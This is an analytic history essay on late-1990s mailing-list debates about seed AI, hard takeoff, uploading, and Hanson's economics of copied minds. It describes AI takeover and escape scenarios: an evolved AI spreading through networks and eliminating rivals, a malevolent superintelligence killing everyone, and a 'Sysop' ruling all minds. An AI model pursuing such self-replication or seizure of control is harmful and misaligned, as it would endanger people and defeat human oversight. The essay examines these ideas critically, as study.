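By May 2001 Yudkowsky had become more confident. He wrote that past a certain threshold an AI "flashes off to superintelligence", and he called the idea that it would stay at human level for fifty years "screamingly anthropomorphic". The earlier model did not justify this added confidence, since he still had no estimate of how much each gain would add to the next. More than a decade after the exchange with More, Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* identified these "returns on cognitive reinvestment" as the key issue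 and agreed with Sandberg that hardly anyone had tried to formalize Good's thesis.

In September 1999, Matt Gingell objected that anyone who has written a program that can understand and improve itself in an open-ended way has already solved the interesting part of the problem. "Precisely," Yudkowsky answered, and said that this summed up the whole problem of seed AI. The builders must therefore first make something that is good at designing minds, although it is easy to read the argument as a promise that the machine will do the hard work.

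### What building one would involve

Yudkowsky's view of how hard that would be changed over time. In the plan he rejected the idea that AI needed only "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware". He thought a few large insights would settle the theory, but he expected a huge amount of original programming, too much for any one team. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, had once said that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays, and 0.3 Manhattan projects". Yudkowsky hoped that most of the Einsteins had already done their part. He thought another 0.3 Manhattan projects and one Drexler (after K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who had made nanotechnology famous) might be enough, and he hoped to be the Drexler.

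Yudkowsky's model was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that used rules of thumb to find new rules of thumb, including better ways of finding them. It had done promising work in fields from game-playing to computer chip design. Yudkowsky considered it the only real attempt at an artificial mind so far, and he found this comforting because it meant there was no long history of failure. Others in AI were more pessimistic because, for decades, learning programs had repeatedly improved for a while and then stalled at a low level. Some researchers called the hope of unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy".

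Yudkowsky proposed starting an industry to get the programming done. Volunteers would write an open-source core, and companies would use it for profitable work, such as finding bugs and making software cheaper to develop, and contribute their improvements to the core. He guessed that $100,000 would get the work started and that $300,000 would fund it for three years. He then changed his mind. Yudkowsky (2000) told the list that May, in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived." After the Singularity Institute opened in July, he added a note to the plan saying that better understanding of seed AI might allow a private team to build one with fewer resources, and that the industry might be unnecessary.

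Ben Goertzel had more practical experience. His company, Webmind, had employed up to 50 scientists and engineers on a general AI before it ran out of money in March 2001. The next month he offered SL4 "a fairly concrete path to the Singularity", which Goertzel (2001), in *Webmind*, sets out in four steps:

1. Someone builds a fairly intelligent AI that people can talk to and teach.
2. People teach it about programming languages, algorithms and data structures.
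3. It writes and improves simple programs.
4. With enough experience of software, mathematics and AI theory, it begins to improve itself.

The SL4 thread was largely about the tools for steps 2 and 3. Goertzel wanted a database of what was known about algorithms and AI, written in formal logic, because he thought a young AI would absorb that more easily than journal articles. The closest existing example was Mizar, a collection of formal mathematics. Patrick McCuller, replying on 26 April, liked the idea but noted that Mizar had taken 28 years to reach some 20,000 theorems and that its notation was too limited for computer science.

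Goertzel also wanted a programming language with exact rules of meaning, so that an AI could prove what a change to its code would do before making it. He ruled out C because a C program can reach into almost any part of the computer's memory, so a proof about one line may have to account for all the rest. He thought Java was too slow but that Microsoft's new C# might do. McCuller defended Java, blaming Webmind's troubles on starting too early and on cheap computers. He recommended 64-bit machines and a different system for passing messages between them.

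Goertzel and Yudkowsky disagreed about when the program should start to change itself. Goertzel put this last. He knew that a small self-modifying program was easy to write but not intelligent, and that an intelligent one would be so intricate that improving it would be very hard. Yudkowsky wanted self-modification from the beginning. His *Milestones for GISAI* (2001) described three stages. In the first, the program would improve its own rules of thumb without understanding them, as Eurisko had, while its builders assembled the parts of a mind by hand. They would set up a single thought in advance and debug the machinery until it ran. They would write a symbol for "three billiard balls", then delete it and see whether the program could form it again unaided. Tic-tac-toe would come later. In the second stage, the program would understand its own design well enough to rewrite itself in machine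 code. In the third, people would mostly teach it, until its skills reached human level.

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) gave the theory behind these milestones. He described intelligence as a system of interdependent, specialised parts arranged in five levels: code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Code is only the bottom level, so a program that could edit code but had no model of the other four levels would have no basis for choosing what to change.

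The milestones message also defines "hard takeoff", a term that became standard. A hard takeoff begins when an AI is improving itself without much further human help and continues until the AI is well past human intelligence. The term usually implies days or months, while "soft takeoff" means years or decades. Goertzel used "hard takeoff" too, but he expected it to last a few years. He was bolder about when it would start, and thought a first version of Webmind could be ready in 9 to 24 months if he found the money and could be rewriting its own code a couple of years after that.

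In February 2002 Goertzel distinguished between a mind that learns within a fixed brain and one that redesigns the brain itself, and put off a mathematical treatment until perhaps the following month. Christian Szegedy, writing from the University of Bonn, replied that nearly all reasonably complex systems can compute the same things, so they differ only in efficiency. To show that one form of self-modification is better, someone would have to choose particular tasks, define a measure and prove a gap, and such proofs are extremely hard to find. The same objection applies to Yudkowsky's distinction between weak and strong self-improvement, which is clear enough but doesn't show how much a system would gain by moving from one to the other.

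### The table of dates

The reason for haste was nanotechnology, which on the lists meant machines that build things atom by atom. If a seed AI was possible, the other arguments would have allowed people fifty years to build it. Yudkowsky expected governments to turn nanotechnology into weapons, and he thought these weapons would lack the built-in features of nuclear weapons that discouraged war. If nobody intervened, he expected the world to end that way, though he admitted that he found it difficult to picture the stages leading to it.

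Den Otter called the seed AI plan reckless "to the point of being suicidal" and proposed instead to upload everyone involved in a project at the same moment. Yudkowsky replied on 23 July 1999 with four dates, each marked "CRNS". A few months later, the plan explained the abbreviation and added three more dates.

| Technology | July 1999 | *The Plan to Singularity* |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 2015 | Even odds by 2010 or earlier |
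| Adults altered to be more rational | – | 2015 |
| AI beyond human level | 2020 | 2020 |
| Devices that join mind and computer | – | 2020 |
| People altered as children begin to contribute | – | 2030 |
| Uploading | 2040 | 2040 |
| Uploading for ordinary people | 2060 | 2060 |

A technology's CRNS ("Current Rate No Singularity") date is when it would arrive if work continued at the present pace and none of the other technologies had yet had any effect. Yudkowsky used these dates to work out deadlines. In June 1999 he had written that a futurist sees possibilities where a Singularitarian sees goals, and the plan likewise treats 2020, the CRNS date for AI, as a date to beat. By the plan's estimates, money and volunteers could bring AI forward to 2010 or even 2005, ahead of nanotechnology, while uploading was thirty years behind nanotechnology and much harder to speed up.

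Yudkowsky calculated that to upload everyone together, den Otter would have to prevent nanotechnological war for 45 years (2015 to 2060), stop Yudkowsky from writing an AI for 40 years, and keep dictators from uploading themselves for 20 years. Den Otter replied that only the first uploads mattered, which reduced the first two figures to 25 and 20 years.

A deeper problem is that the dates cannot simply be subtracted, because by Yudkowsky's own definition each assumes that the other technologies have had no effect. If nanotechnology arrived in 2015, it would supply instruments for scanning brains and computers to run them on, so uploading would arrive before 2040. Yudkowsky partly answered this in the plan by arguing that machines that work safely inside a living body are much more advanced than weapons that work in the open air, so the weapons would come first. That argument also weakens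 Atkins's hope that medical nanotechnology would make brain implants safe in time. But it does not support a gap of 25 years, let alone 45.

Most of the case depended on the order of the dates. If uploading came before AI, den Otter's plan would no longer require anyone to stop Yudkowsky. If nanotechnology came in 2100, there would be time to try augmentation, or to think for longer about what goals the AI should have. The order counted heavily against uploading, but it favoured AI less than it seemed to, because it put devices that join mind and computer at the same date as AI and altered adults five years earlier. To prefer AI to those, Yudkowsky had to rely on the claims that AI was easier to accelerate and would go further once it arrived.

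His principle for comparing such choices was to multiply the probability of each outcome by its value and add up the results. In his example, one action has a 50 per cent chance of leading to a Singularity and a 30 per cent chance of leading to nanotechnological war, while for another action the chances are 45 and 20 per cent. If a Singularity is worth 1, a war −1 and anything else 0, the first action scores 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.20 and the second 0.45 − 0.2 = 0.25. The second is therefore better, because it lowers the chance of war by 10 percentage points and the chance of a Singularity by only 5. From this he argued that people who preferred uploading should not sabotage AI, because infighting would delay both and make war more likely.

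The calculation changes if the AI itself might cause the disaster. At the time, Yudkowsky gave that possibility little weight. He doubted that it mattered whether a grown-up mind had started out as a baby human or a baby AI. In December 2004, he listed his belief in the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences among his earlier mistakes.

Others shared his confidence about nanotechnology. He took the date 2015 from a forecast by Drexler in *Wired* magazine. As late as 2005, nanotechnology specialists writing on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) would not guess when human-level AI might come, if ever, but felt safe forecasting general-purpose molecular manufacturing.

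### Is code really easier to change than a brain?

Changing a program seemed obviously easier than operating on a brain in 1999, when programs were far simpler than minds and engineers had spent decades inventing languages to make them readable. Without those languages, a program is a long string of ones and zeros, which nobody would find easier to improve than a brain. Perhaps code looks easy to edit only because no program yet does anything as complicated as thinking. A program that did might understand its own code no better than people understand their own brains. Yudkowsky insisted that a transhuman AI would not be small, which makes the objection stronger.

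He could answer that people would design a seed AI to be understood, and would give it a special sense for code. That reply is reasonable for a program that people write by hand, but the AI systems of the 2020s are not made that way. Engineers write a fairly short program that sets up a neural network, a vast array of numbers called weights, and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network gets better at a task such as predicting the next word of a text. Almost everything the system can do is in the weights, which no one wrote or can read the way they would read code.

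| | Living brain | Hand-written program | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone read how it works? | Only in small part | Yes, from the source code | The training program, yes; the weights, only in small part |
| How does one make a chosen change? | Drugs, surgery or genes, all crude | Edit the line | Train it further, or edit the training program and start again |
| Can one keep a copy? | No | Yes | Yes |
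| How does one test a change? | On one person, over months or years | On a copy, often in seconds | On many copies at once, after training that may take months |

The objection is therefore right that a trained network has no privileged view of its own design. To build a better successor, an AI has to do much as its makers did: alter the training program, pay for the computing time and see what comes out. But the objection is wrong about copying, which still gives an AI a great advantage over a brain. The AI can try a thousand changes on copies of itself without understanding why any of them works, and discard the 999 that fail. An upload could do the same, so this part of Yudkowsky's argument is still a reason to prefer digital minds to enhanced living brains, but no longer a reason to prefer AI to uploads.

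Trial and error also needs a way to tell which trials succeeded. This is simple if the aim is a faster search routine, which can be timed, and much harder if the aim is better judgement. Szegedy asked for tasks and measures in 2002. An article on self-improving AI in Der Spiegel (2026) quotes a researcher named Yang, who calls verification "the real gap" on the way to autonomous systems. Yang argues that the process may stop after the first loop if an AI does not know whether what it has made is good or bad.

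### What came first

In July 1999, Yudkowsky and den Otter disagreed about whether uploads or de novo AI, meaning AI that people design or train without copying a particular brain, would arrive first. Yudkowsky expected AI to come first, and he was right. By the end of 2026, AI was in everyday use and nobody had uploaded a person.

Yudkowsky was wrong about how AI would be built. The builders of modern AI succeeded with something close to the approach he had dismissed, a few simple principles and a lot of hardware, along with a great deal of text. They did not assemble thoughts by hand or wait for the program to rewrite itself in machine code. The Singularity Institute did not produce a seed AI by 2005 or 2010, and Webmind did not hold the conversations Goertzel had promised for 2002. Yudkowsky's estimate of 2020 for AI at the then-current rate of progress was much more accurate than his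 target. Large language models were beginning to write fluent prose and simple programs around then, although they were not yet beyond human level.

The modest part of his plan, that AI should first be useful as a programmer's assistant, has held up well. Der Spiegel describes developers who write much more code in the same time with AI's help, though they must check it line by line. Companies now use such tools in AI research too, so AI does part of the work of improving AI, as he predicted. Yang does not count this as genuine recursive self-improvement. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a veteran AI researcher whom the magazine also interviewed, expects future models to overcome the remaining barriers.

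The worst failure was the deadline. In the plan, Yudkowsky had given a 95 per cent chance that nanotechnology would arrive between 2002 and 2020, and then moved the most likely date forward. At the end of 2026 there are still no general-purpose machines that build things atom by atom, and no arsenals of the weapons he feared, so the people he was urging to hurry in 2000 had at least 25 years to work with.

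## The case for uploading people before AI arrives

Den Otter and Eugen Leitl both wanted people to become uploads before anyone built a powerful AI, but for different reasons. Den Otter feared for his own survival and regarded any superhuman mind other than his own as a threat, whether it had started out as a program or as a person, so he had to be among the first uploads. Leitl feared that competition among minds that copy themselves could wipe people out even if none of those minds wished them harm. He cared more about whether uploads could compete with AI than about being among the first.

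### Den Otter's argument from survival

In March 1999, four months before he and Yudkowsky argued over dates, den Otter had stated his premise that nobody can predict what a superhuman mind will do and that everyone else is at its mercy. He therefore preferred no Singularity at all to one in which he did not become superhuman himself. Another list member, Michael Lorrey, pointed out that if nobody let anyone else go first, nobody would ever upload. He suggested screening candidates with lie detectors and having them swear an oath of office. Den Otter replied that good liars would pass, that the rich and powerful would refuse the test, and that even a sincere altruist might change completely after the upgrade. Since he trusted nobody, he proposed a "Singularity group" whose members would pool their money and skills and then upload at the same moment, so that no one had a head start.

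In July den Otter defended the plan by comparing how much damage nanotechnology and AI could do. He wrote that people could hide from nanotechnological weapons, fight them or escape into space, but that none of this would work against a superhuman AI. He argued that AI, unlike nanotechnology, left hardly any room for error. He later added that most people would probably survive even a full-scale nuclear war, whereas a malevolent AI would kill everyone. He accepted that uploading was probably harder than AI, but took this as a reason to put more effort into uploading and to discourage work on conscious machines. Hughes (1999), in *IA vs. AI was*, took den Otter's side and complained that the two of them seemed to be in the minority.

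Den Otter also argued that a rational superintelligence would limit the number of other superintelligences. Max More had objected that more minds would mean more partners to trade with. Den Otter answered that a mind able to redesign itself needs neither help nor company, so it would gain nothing from others of its kind and would be worse off with them, because they use up resources and might attack.

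Yudkowsky replied that survival is a means to most goals but not all. Someone who wants to maximise human happiness might rationally die for it. He was right, but a mind that values survival only as a means can still endanger its rivals. He gave a better reply in March 2000, when he argued that a mind whose goals include giving every human the chance to flourish would defeat its own purpose by killing people for their resources. That argument holds only if the mind keeps this goal. By then the two men agreed that nobody could force goals on a sufficiently advanced mind, and Yudkowsky summed up their shared view of an AI's motives as "a coinflip".

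### Could a group upload together?

Yudkowsky first argued against the plan from his table of dates, saying that den Otter could not hold back weapons, AI and rival uploaders for decades. His other objections did not depend on the dates.

In a passage that Hughes quoted the next day, Yudkowsky put den Otter's chance of being among the first six uploads at one in a billion, or six places among six billion people. He then raised it to 1 per cent, which he called extremely optimistic, and compared it with a 10 per cent chance that AIs would be benevolent, which he called extremely pessimistic. He concluded that den Otter would do ten times better to work on AI. Den Otter answered that the group might have 600 or 6,000 members, and that nobody would choose to enter a machine that kills nine users out of ten. He put the chance of survival under his plan at better than 10 per cent for everyone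 and up to 50 per cent for those who took part. Neither man had evidence for these figures.

Yudkowsky was arguing on den Otter's terms here. He had declared that his first allegiance was not to humanity, and he told den Otter that it was not his job to care whether humanity survived.

Another objection was that the first people to upload would be "suicide volunteers". Yudkowsky expected rough scans that destroyed the brain to come before perfect scans that left it intact. Den Otter wanted to start with animals, work up to apes, and then recruit people who did not grasp what uploading could lead to, such as keen gamers. Once he had uploaded himself, he would test each upgrade on slowed-down copies of himself, then delete the copies or merge with them. Yudkowsky asked whether the copies would mind. He also argued that by the time one computer could secretly run 6,000 people, much cruder methods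 would be enough to produce a superhuman AI.

The hardest problem was keeping the members equal in ability. If each upload's ability doubled every day, a member who started three days early would stay eight times as able as the others. Den Otter's preferred method made this worse. He believed that scanning a brain would only create a copy and do nothing for the original person, so by "uploading" he meant gradually replacing the brain with hardware. Because a gradual process has no single starting moment, the group would have to keep everyone equally able throughout the surgery.

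Den Otter thought that AIs without consciousness might keep the group's members equal up to a point, but admitted that "sooner or later it's every upload for himself". He hoped that the members would compromise because none would risk a lethal fight with equals. The plan therefore depended on them staying equal, but according to his own theory, each had a motive to get ahead.

In late 1999 Yudkowsky offered to operate the uploading machine himself and then walk away, or to write an AI that would keep the members advancing at the same pace. Den Otter replied that Yudkowsky could hide almost anything in the source code, so the others would still have to trust him, but he called the idea an elegant compromise and offered to help. The following March, in *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky (2000) proposed a "Sysop", a superintelligence named after the operator of a computer system. It would let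 everyone upload and upgrade but prevent them from harming one another.

He argued that den Otter's group would end up building a Sysop anyway. If attack is easier than defence, a thousand uploads will fight until one is left. But owning the whole solar system is not a thousand times as much fun as owning a thousandth of it, so each member would prefer a peace treaty. Since they could not trust one another to enforce it, they would need a machine to do so, and den Otter would again be relying on an AI.

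Yudkowsky gave each of the thousand members a 0.1 per cent chance of success without a Sysop, and gave a Sysop a 30 per cent chance of working. When den Otter asked where the figures came from, he said he had pulled the 30 per cent "out of thin air". The 0.1 per cent came from counting one winner in a thousand members, which is correct only if they fight until only one is left. If they could keep the peace, all thousand would succeed.

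Den Otter answered that 0.1 per cent control was still better than none. He thought that if people did build a Sysop, they should build between three and ten of them and carry out only the commands that a majority of the Sysops approved, as with the computers in an airliner. Voting can catch a fault in one machine, but not a design mistake that they all share.

Yudkowsky found a real weakness in the plan, but he did not show that people should build the Sysop before they upload. Den Otter had told More that experimenting with powerful AI would be safer after becoming superhuman. Yudkowsky thought the upgrade itself was the danger, because human minds did not evolve to survive changes to their architecture. He said that even from a selfish point of view, he would rather trust an AI than an upload of himself.

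### Bradbury on which hardware comes first

Yudkowsky said that he favoured AI because he expected it to be the first desirable technology to arrive, and that he would be "a big uploading fan" if the order were reversed. On 4 August 1999 Bradbury argued that the order depended on which of two inventions came first.

Bradbury thought that with a diamondoid nanoassembler, a form of nanotechnology that would work in diamond-like material, people could go from nothing to 10<sup>25</sup> times the computing power of a brain within weeks or months. Superintelligence would come first, and with so much capacity for simulation, someone would soon work out how to upload people. Uploading would come first if chemists built a computer from molecules that assemble themselves before anyone had a nanoassembler. There would then be enough hardware to run an upload but no easy way to turn the solar system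 into a giant computer.

Bradbury considered only hardware, but uploading also requires a brain scan, and a computer powerful enough to run a brain can run an AI just as well. Leitl expected molecular electronics to favor AI instead, because badly written software would leave most of the new capacity idle until an AI took it over. AI did come before uploading, though without an assembler.

### Leitl's argument from evolution

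Leitl made his case in September and October 2000, in the same thread in which he criticised Atkins's plan to augment people. Leitl stated it most fully in May 2001. Put together, the steps are these:

1. Hardware improves faster than people's ability to write software for it, so more and more computing power goes to waste.
2. Someone uses artificial evolution to breed an AI that exploits this spare capacity, and it gets into the network by accident or design.
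3. It improves itself, eliminates every other contender and spreads altered copies of itself.
4. Copying a program is much faster than adding computers, so the copies soon run out of room and compete. If every copy made another each hour, one program would fill a million computers in 20 hours.
5. The fittest copies survive, and people die as a side effect of the resources that the survivors consume.

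Another member, J. R. Molloy, suggested breeding only from the friendliest AIs. Leitl replied that only the AI that began to improve itself would matter, and asked why that one should remain friendly. Even if it did, he argued, its altered copies would compete with one another, and kindness to people would not help them win.

Sandberg pointed out that Leitl was assuming a sudden jump in the quality of software. If hardware progress slowed for a while, companies would have a strong incentive to use their machines better, and the spare capacity might shrink gradually. Leitl defended artificial evolution, saying that researchers had tried it only with tiny populations and fixed rules of mutation. But he conceded there seemed to be a barrier that might take "several decades of hard work" to get through. That would leave more time for uploading and make the danger less urgent than he had suggested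 the day before.

### Immature and mature uploads

Leitl did not think an ordinary upload could survive among evolved AIs. Programmers don't understand the brain well enough to simplify it, so they would have to simulate its neurons in detail, which is slow and takes a lot of power. An evolved AI would fit its hardware closely and use it far more efficiently.

He therefore distinguished two kinds of upload. An immature upload is a detailed simulation of a person's neurons, taken more or less directly from a scan. Leitl called it "very human", apart from its potential immortality and its greater control over itself and its surroundings. A mature upload is a descendant of that simulation, heavily edited or evolved to suit the hardware. It would need a fraction of the resources and run 1,000 to 1,000,000 times faster than a living person. It would live through a year in about nine hours at the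 lower speed and about half a minute at the higher.

Leitl also defined maturity as the stage at which a population of uploads can live alongside evolved AIs without being wiped out. This makes mature uploads safe by definition, but it does not show that anyone can make one. He wrote only that there was "supposedly" a path from immature uploads to mature ones. He wanted researchers to start with a simulated nematode worm and work up to humans.

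Leitl therefore wanted no one to build AI by artificial evolution until mature uploads existed. When Molloy asked how he would keep AIs friendly, he said he knew of no method and that only this delay might work. He did not believe people could give up a technology permanently, but thought they might slow one down while speeding up another. By his own account AI was easier than uploading, so the delay would have to last until uploading caught up, and he did not explain how anyone would enforce it.

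Yudkowsky asked in April 2001 why a delay should reduce the danger at all. He compared accepting a 20 per cent risk of extinction with accepting a 1 per cent chance of no risk and a 99 per cent chance of a 60 per cent risk. The second choice gives an overall risk of 0.99 × 60, or about 59 per cent. He thought a ban would lead to the higher risk, because rogue groups would build AI or nanotechnology in secret. His numbers were only an illustration. But Leitl had said that any non-negligible chance of disaster was reason enough to wait, and since waiting also carries such a chance, he needed some estimate of his own.

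It is also unclear how much of a person would be left in a mature upload. In 2009 Paul Fernhout, writing on another mailing list, compared evolved programs to "digital piranha", a trillion of which could fit in the space of one clumsy upload. He thought adapting the upload to survive them would break its continuity with the original person. Leitl similarly expected uploads under these pressures to become indistinguishable from AIs, but he saw this as the way to escape extinction. Uploads that copy themselves would also compete with one another, and Hanson (1994) had already argued in *If Uploads Come First* that cheap copying could make evolution a powerful influence on human values again.

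### Would superhuman minds have to compete?

Yudkowsky agreed with Leitl that one self-improving AI would outstrip the rest, but he did not see why it should then split into many competing kinds. On 27 September 2000 he asked what goal would lead a designed mind to do that. He argued that splitting would not make the mind friendlier, safer or happier, and that only a mind with an explicit drive to reproduce and diversify, even at its own expense, would have a reason to do it.

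Leitl answered that it needed no such goal. Wherever things copy themselves imperfectly and resources are limited, some copies will do better than others. When Molloy accused him of thinking of AIs as people, Leitl said he had been thinking of a Petri dish. Bacteria don't wish to evolve, but those that divide faster soon outnumber the others.

Leitl was right that selection can occur without any desire to reproduce. But it requires a population, as he acknowledged in another message that day, so the question was whether the winning AI would remain a single mind.

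Yudkowsky assumed that there would be no competition. In an exchange in late 1998, he listed each side's assumptions. His own included that sufficiently intelligent minds would all discover the same objectively right goals and so have nothing to fight about. Leitl had warned that in a civilisation of identical minds, a fault in one part could spread like a brush fire. Yudkowsky replied that the complexity of any attacker produced by random errors grows only as the logarithm of computing power, so each thousandfold increase would add the same fixed amount to the defences required. His argument does not cover deliberate attacks, which he did not expect.

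Leitl assumed that a single mind could not control a large region for long. Either it would stop growing, which would limit its reach, or it would send copies of itself elsewhere and so create a population. Distance makes this more plausible, because light takes at least three minutes to reach Mars. That is nearly six years to a mind running a million times faster than a person, so a copy there would have to make its own decisions. In 2002 Leitl added that a Sysop would need great resources to predict what everyone under its control might do, and Yudkowsky asked him for the numbers.

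Yudkowsky later found a better argument, which did not depend on objective morality. On SL4 in January 2004, he listed the conditions that selection needs besides limited resources. Perry Metzger, who thought competition would continue, disputed each of them.

| Yudkowsky's condition | Metzger's reply |
|---|---|
| Frequent deaths that free up resources | Many microbes have no fixed lifespan but still evolve, and badly prepared minds will die when they meet better prepared ones |
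| Competing types with heritable traits | Any change creates competing types |
| Large differences in those traits | Small ones are enough at first, and different experiences can produce them |
| Large differences in reproductive success | Slight advantages add up like compound interest |
| A link between heritable traits and success | This matters less if minds design their descendants |
| Many generations | Breeders have transformed animals in about six to twelve |

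Two of Metzger's replies are inconsistent. A 1 per cent advantage in each generation multiplies a type's relative numbers by about 20,000 over 1,000 generations, but by only about 1.1 over ten. Breeders get fast results because they decide which animals reproduce, which is selection directed by an intelligent mind. Boudry and Friederich make a similar point in *The Selfish Machine*, replying to a recent argument that natural selection will give AI systems drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources. They argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and is less so when intelligent designers steer it.

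A computer can also copy a program exactly and check the result, so copies need not be imperfect. Leitl's argument is strongest if many AIs with different owners and goals are already competing when they become superhuman. It is much weaker if one AI has already won, as he expected, and aims to keep its copies the same.

### The people left behind

Leitl thought it unlikely that anyone on the list would be among the first mature uploads. Everyone else would depend on what he called "posthuman kindness", because the uploads would have to protect them from AI and also choose not to kill them. His plan did nothing to secure that kindness, and editing and competition might remove it from the uploads strong enough to help. Den Otter would not have trusted those uploads anyway.

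Some people would also refuse to upload. Molloy asked what was wrong with letting the Amish, who reject much modern technology, go extinct. Leitl replied that nothing was wrong with it in principle, but that as a human being he would object. He would offer them the choice, forcibly upload those who refused, erase their memory of what had happened and let them believe that their lives had gone on as before. They could live as they liked for as long as he could spare the resources. He admitted that this was ethically "iffy".

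In May 2001 Leitl suggested telling people instead. They would have a day or two to decide whether they liked being an upload. This is more honest, but they could not return to their bodies, so anyone who still objected could only choose to die. Leitl justified the plan by arguing that those who stayed behind would probably die anyway once superhuman minds began to remake the world. If he was right, leaving them alone would not save them, but his plan would still let the first uploads overrule everyone else's decisions about their own minds and bodies.

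Leitl also worried that the first uploads might not wait for the others, in which case "we're dead meat, too". A one-year wait would feel like a thousand years to a mature upload, even at the lowest speed he gave.

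## Hanson's forecast of an economy of copied minds

Robin Hanson asked what uploads would do for a living, whereas Den Otter and Leitl thought of them as rivals in a fight for survival. Hanson worked out an answer over Christmas 1993, halfway through his first year as a graduate student in economics, and published it in the Extropians' magazine as *If Uploads Come First*. The essay is short and has no equations, but people were still arguing about its conclusions more than twenty years later.

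Hanson started from the possibility that AI is very hard to build. He had formed that impression during nine years in AI research, though he noted that many in the field disagreed. If so, computers might match the brain's raw power long before anyone could write a mind to run on them. Copying a brain might get around the problem. Programmers can "port" a program, or move it to a new machine or language, without knowing how it works, as long as they understand the language it is written in. To port a brain, scientists would need a good enough model of its small parts, such as synapses or cells, and a record of every part in one particular brain and how the parts connect. They would not need to know how those parts produce thought.

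The order of the inventions affects the economics. Hanson compared having loyal human-level AIs to owning a hundred slaves as skilled as oneself, which would leave little reason to work. Without AI, almost everything people make depends on human ability, and anyone who can supply more of it cheaply will make a lot of money.

### The contract lawyer

Hanson imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer, and someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The copy would have none of her possessions and would have to find its own job, but it would have all her training and could start work at once. Hanson assumes that she doesn't care whether there are more people like herself, so she agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living. That depends on whether its wage would cover its costs. The copy could even borrow the price of its own brain and body and repay the loan from its earnings.

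Hanson gave no figures, so these are invented. Suppose that 10,000 human lawyers earn $100,000 a year each and would leave the profession if the wage fell below $30,000. Clients spend the same total on contracts whatever the price, so halving the wage doubles the number of lawyers they hire. Each copy pays $4,000 a year on its loan and $3,000 for power, space and repairs, and wants at least $3,000 to spend on itself.

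| Stage (invented figures) | Yearly wage | Lawyers at work | Who they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before uploads | $100,000 | 10,000 | All human |
| Copying under way | $50,000 | 20,000 | Half human, half copies |
| Copying stops | $10,000 | 100,000 | All copies of a few uploads |
| Other uploads accept $1,000 for themselves | $8,000 | 125,000 | All copies of those other uploads |

A copy earning $100,000 a year has $90,000 left after its costs, so lenders are eager to finance it. Copying stops when the wage reaches $10,000, because one more copy would push the wage below a copy's costs. The assumption about clients' spending affects the final number of lawyers but not the final wage, which depends only on a copy's costs and so falls again if hardware gets cheaper.

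Even if most uploads refused to copy themselves, the outcome would be the same as long as a few were willing and competed with each other. Hanson recognised that a single family of copies might agree to limit its numbers to keep up the price of its labour. He also expected uploads to take over some trades later than others. Early uploads would lack ordinary bodies, so janitors would be safer than programmers, and a large family of similar minds might do badly at creative work. A trade that no upload had learned would be safe only briefly, since a copy could also borrow money to train for it.

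### Who gains, and which minds multiply

In the example, clients get ten times as much legal work for the same billion dollars, and lenders and hardware makers also gain. Total wealth therefore rises while wages fall, and whether a displaced human lawyer ends up richer depends on what she owns. Hanson advised readers to spread their savings across mutual funds and other assets, and to look for ways to sell a share of their future wages in advance. If too few people did so, he preferred taxing uploads to banning them, though he noted that this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich if each copy is counted separately.

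This shows only that almost everyone could gain. Someone who owns nothing except the ability to work would lose nearly everything unless a government stepped in.

The last row of the table shows how selection works. Uploads who accept less would replace those who want more, so the population would soon consist mostly of copies of a few capable people who value life even when it is hard. Lenders would speed this up by looking for such people. Hanson did not expect uploads to become as poor as possible, because those who copied themselves for the sake of it would run out of money. In the long run, selection would favour the choices that earned a line of copies the highest return on its investments.

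He expected attitudes to death to change for the same reason. Suppose a copy has a small chance of earning a fortune and will otherwise go broke and lose its hardware. Uploads who regard that loss as death will decline the gamble, while those who regard it as little worse than forgetting a party after drinking too much will accept, and over many such gambles the second kind will become more common. Children would be rare because copying a trained adult would avoid the years needed to raise a child.

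The first few dozen people to upload might fill almost every kind of job with billions of copies of themselves. Hanson used this as an argument for developing uploading quickly. The longer politics delayed uploading, the cheaper computers would be when it came, and the further the first uploads could get ahead before anyone else joined them. A late transition would also be more sudden, and so more likely to cause wars.

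### A person seven millimetres tall

To illustrate how strange this world might look, Hanson calculated how small an uploaded mind's body could be. He assumed that running a brain at ordinary speed takes 10<sup>15</sup> instructions per second and 10<sup>15</sup> bits of fast memory, and that engineers could build the computer from the tiny mechanical parts Drexler had described. The computer would fit inside the head of a human-shaped body about 7 mm tall. Small bodies move faster than large ones, so this body would move about 260 times as fast as a person's, which is about 260 times taller. The brain could run fast enough to control it on about 16 watts.

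Sixteen watts is less than a light bulb used in 1994, but the tiny body would have little skin through which to lose the heat. A resting person gives off about 100 watts through nearly 70,000 times as much skin, so each square centimetre of the tiny body would have to lose about 10,000 times as much heat. Hanson thought such people would glow like Tinkerbell in air, or might live underwater to keep cool. Billions could share one high-rise building, under an artificial sun that rose every five and a half minutes.

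The wage argument doesn't depend on any of this. It applies equally to uploads on ordinary servers, as long as running one costs less than feeding and housing a person.

### How fast would such an economy grow?

In a September 1998 message to the Extropians list, *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, Hanson said he had "finally" done some formal analysis and announced a model that covered both uploads and AIs. His paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* presents the model and explains why machines had raised wages for two centuries and might still lower them. A machine that does one part of a job makes the other parts more valuable, so wages rise while machines do few jobs. When machines can do nearly all jobs, a worker's labor is worth no more than that of the machine that could replace her, and wages fall as fast as computer prices.

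The model's formula for the yearly growth rate is:

growth = (a + αh + γp) ÷ (1 − β − γ)

Here a is the rate at which general technology improves (1 per cent a year), h is the rate at which the human population grows (1.5 per cent), and p is the rate at which computer prices fall (about 35 per cent, which halves them every two years). The weights α, β and γ measure how much output depends on human labour (0.25), on capital such as factories and education (0.5), and on computers (0.02). These figures give 0.021 ÷ 0.48, or growth of about 4.3 per cent a year.

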